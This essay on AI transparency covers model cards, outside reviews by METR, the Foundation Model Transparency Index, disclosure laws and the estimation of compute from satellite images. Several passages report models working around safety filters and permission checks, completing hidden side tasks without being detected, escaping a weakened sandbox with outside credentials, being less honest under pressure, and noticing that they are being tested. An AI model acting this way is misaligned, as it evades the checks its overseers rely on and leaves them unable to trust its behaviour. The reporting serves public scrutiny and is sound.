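One of Anthropic's main safety claims is that the risk from automated AI research is low. It reports that outside testing by METR produced findings "consistent with this assessment". This gives the claim some support, but the wording is Anthropic's, and findings can be consistent with a conclusion without supporting it much.

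The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published in November, shows how much this difference can matter. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes METR's view that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research. This reassurance is stronger because METR had tested an early version that was better at such research than the released one. A separate threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research, was harder to judge. Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by a factor of 1.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. When it refitted its calculation 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher.

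Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling on this evidence, and he seems right. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in an update to its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. A reader who saw METR's name in the card could easily have assumed that METR had settled this question too.

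Outside reviewers can also reject a developer's argument. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, a separate document about catastrophic dangers, and did not think that the section "adequately supports its conclusion". METR criticised a staff survey for its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, but that the report relied substantially on non-public tests and monitoring. A report with no redactions can therefore still leave out most of the evidence.

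Readers have to take Anthropic's word for much of the rest of the September card. The company judges that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It admits some uncertainty about this. Outsiders would need access to Mythos 5.1, the test materials and people with the right expertise to check the company's judgment.

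Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or permission checks during use inside the company, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored, or fewer than 100 per million. The card's summary doesn't give the number of completions monitored, so its readers can't tell whether Anthropic saw a handful of cases or thousands.

Anthropic's monitoring found no long-running deception. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Finding no deception is weaker evidence that there was none when a model is better at hiding what it does.

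Anthropic's admissions are easier to believe. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own behaviour from "very low" to "low", and reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. A company has little reason to invent such findings. It has more reason to invent claims that a model is dangerously good at something customers will pay for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for hacking skill, a warning that also advertises the model to security firms.

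Even a precise test result may not predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them from reaching anything outside. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of them, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

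### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much developers disclose across the industry. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, covering how a company built its main model, the model itself and what happens after release. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, such as naming its five main sources of licensed data or disclosing how much energy it used in training.

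The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards points for disclosure, so a company that discloses a serious risk scores the same as one that discloses a small risk. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the Index team also publishes its reasons for each score, so outsiders can check the scoring.

| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Average | Highest |
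|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The Index team, from public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the team | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven of the companies; the team for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, which let companies disclose previously undisclosed facts in their reports to the team. Each company did so on an average of 16.6 indicators.

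The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loss of earlier progress. Meta's score dropped by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon lost six points or fewer. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Adding xAI and Midjourney, which the team had not scored before, lowered the average. Without them it would have been about 46, still 12 points below the 2024 figure. The way the team gathered information also changed. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that Mistral wrote its own report in 2024, but the team compiled the company's 2025 report. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, partly because they know where to find the answers.

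The indicators also changed, for the first time since the Index began, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The team added questions about data acquisition, usage and monitoring. It also made several existing indicators harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. A company that published the same facts in both years could therefore have lost points.

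The 17-point fall is thus weak evidence of how much more secretive companies became. The best evidence is information that a company has stopped publishing. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although it still had one of the highest scores.

Comparisons between companies within 2025 are more reliable because all of them were scored on the same indicators. Wan and colleagues found that developers often publish test results but give too little detail to reproduce them. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or memorized test material.

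Stanford does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December. The latest scores are for models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which newer models surpassed long ago.

### Late, missing and corrected cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, but didn't publish a model card until about three weeks later. Google said this was because the first release was experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. It gave no clear public reason for the delay, though its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

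OpenAI's explanation is reasonable if a new model adds little to what an older one can do. Google's is less convincing because people were already using the experimental version, and any danger would have started when they got access to it. Each company decided for itself whether its usual practice applied.

Publishing on time also has a drawback, because a team rushing to meet a release date makes mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists corrections made two days after release, including to several charts labeled with the wrong model's name. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the original test wrongly. Both companies dated their changes, so anyone who had quoted the old figures could see what was different. Without dated corrections, a monitor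 would need to save every version of a card to notice that a number had changed.

### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card.

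| Rules | What the public gets | What goes only to officials | What developers may leave out of the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments for each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of serious incidents | Trade secrets; details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours | Similar to California |
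| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Summary of training data; for code signatories, a summary of the safety framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Technical documentation, including training compute; full model report | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |

New York passed a stricter bill in 2025 but later amended it to follow California's more closely. It still requires faster reporting of incidents than California does, which normally allows 15 days.

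The EU, unlike California, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must name the large public datasets they used and list the websites from which they took the most material. The EU AI Office, which supervises these models, can also ask how much computing power went into training, but it does not have to tell anyone else.

None of these laws requires a developer to publish its test questions, the number of attempts or full results. A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a summary that no outsider could check. But California forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and each violation of the law can bring a fine of up to $1 million. That gives companies a reason to word their claims carefully, though the fine is small compared with the revenue from a successful model.

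SB 53 would also make it harder for a company to publish a card three weeks late, because the law requires the report to appear no later than the model. A company might still dispute what counts as deployment, since the law exempts giving outsiders a model mainly to help develop or evaluate it.

The redaction rule is one of the law's better features because readers at least know when something is missing. A developer that redacts information must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years.

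Lawsuits may reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records that it would never put in a system card. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents in which the company allegedly lost control of its AI agents, including the July attack on Hugging Face. But getting records this way is slow, and the public may not see all of them.

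### Counting cooling fans from space

Some facts about AI development are hard to hide because data centers are very large buildings. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, uses satellite images and public records to estimate how much computing power each one contains.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with free Sentinel-2 images, which are sharp enough to show when a company clears land and puts roofs on buildings. Epoch then uses much sharper images to identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and the fans on each one. A fan one metre wide is about three pixels across at a resolution of 30 centimetres, but covers a hundredth of a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image.

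Cooling equipment is a good clue because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. In simplified form, the calculation is:

IT power = cooling units × heat each can remove × share in use

computing capacity = IT power ÷ power needed per H100-equivalent

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. This unit lets analysts add up the computing power of different kinds of chips. If a site has 100 cooling units that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, and 20 are spares, it can support about 120 megawatts of IT power. An analyst who mistook the spares for working units would estimate 150 megawatts.

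Outsiders can check satellite images against permits. According to TechSpot, Epoch estimated that Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, draws about 691 megawatts, using pictures of the cooling equipment, land-use maps and permits for gas turbines.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of a Google site in Nebraska at 237 megawatts and its computing capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents as of September 2026, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch expects the site to reach 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. Power would rise by two thirds, while computing capacity would more than quadruple. Most of the expected growth in computing capacity therefore depends on Google installing more efficient chips, which satellite images can't show because the chips are indoors.

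Even the present figure depends on assumptions about the chips. If, for illustration, the power estimate were wrong by up to 20 percent and the power needed per H100-equivalent by up to 25 percent, the true capacity could be anywhere from about 127,000 to 318,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* claims that analysts can estimate capacity within "surprisingly narrow margins". This claim is more plausible for power, which analysts can check against permits, than for computing capacity. It is even less certain who uses the chips. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

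The method depends on commercial satellite images. Epoch's sharp image of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, came from Airbus. If Airbus and its competitors stopped selling such images, Epoch could still use Sentinel-2 to see roofs being built, but could not count the cooling fans. The AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi is in the region where American satellite operators have been withholding images since March 2026.

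Epoch has released the satellite images it commissioned (Epoch AI, 2025), so anyone can check its counts fairly easily by repeating them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares Epoch with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also uses satellite images to estimate data center activity but sells its model to companies. It also points out that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images, so a newcomer could follow the arithmetic and still mistake a backup generator for a cooling unit.

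The same approach can work in countries where companies disclose even less. According to its *AI data centers*, Epoch AI published a report in November 2026 on Huawei's Horinger data center in China.

### Why training compute has become harder to estimate

A data center's capacity shows how much computing a company could do there, but not how much it used to train a particular model. The amount used, called training compute, matters because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because California and the EU use it to decide which models their rules cover.

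It used to be easy to estimate. For a standard language model, the number of calculations is roughly:

training compute = 6 × parameters × words of training data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the units of text it processes, often shorter than a word. OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and had trained on about 300 billion tokens. Those figures imply that training took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. In 2023 OpenAI published neither figure for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

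The formula also fits newer models less well. Many use only some of their parameters for each token, so even a leaked total parameter count could mislead. Developers increasingly train models by having them attempt problems many times and rewarding the successful attempts. The computing this takes depends on the number and length of the attempts, which an outsider can't work out from the size of the finished model.

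Analysts can start from the hardware instead, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. If Google used the whole Omaha site to train one model for 90 days, with the chips running at 40 percent of their top speed, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁶ calculations. If it used a quarter of the site for 30 days, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁵. California's threshold of 10²⁶ falls between these figures, so even a perfect estimate of the site's capacity would not show whether the law covered a model trained there. Google might use some of the chips to answer customers' questions or run small experiments, and a company can also spread one training run across several sites.

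### Telling the public or only the regulator

Trade secrecy is a strong reason to withhold training methods. Anthropic paid to learn which techniques work, and a rival could copy them from a detailed enough system card. Anthropic's worry about speeding up rivals, which it raised about METR's evidence, also applies to system cards.

This reason barely applies to the details outsiders need to check a safety test. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from knowing that a rival's model failed a weapons test in 47 of 50 attempts with its filters switched off. The result may embarrass the company, but that is a poor reason to withhold it.

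The arguments for and against publishing training compute are more evenly balanced. Rivals could use the total to estimate how much a company had spent, but not to learn how to train the model. Regulators need the figure to apply their thresholds, so giving it to officials, as in the EU, is a reasonable minimum. Publishing a broad range, such as "between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷", would let outsiders check whether the right rules were being applied while revealing little about the company's costs.

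Security justifies giving some material only to regulators. The public doesn't need to read the prompts that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen, or a description of an unfixed vulnerability in a developer's security. A government body can examine this material and, unlike a newspaper, compel a company to answer questions.

But a regulator can be short of staff, miss a mistake or prefer not to embarrass an important company. If it alone holds the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it did its job. The dispute over Anthropic's research speed was useful because Anthropic had published its estimate and the range around it, so a critic with no special access could see that the range included the threshold. If Anthropic had given those numbers only to officials, the public would have learned just that the model was below the threshold.

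Regulators could therefore receive the full record, while the public gets the model version, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts, the complete scores and a description of anything left out. A developer could still label an awkward result a trade secret, but California's five-year rule would require it to keep the original on file, and a court might later order the developer to produce it.
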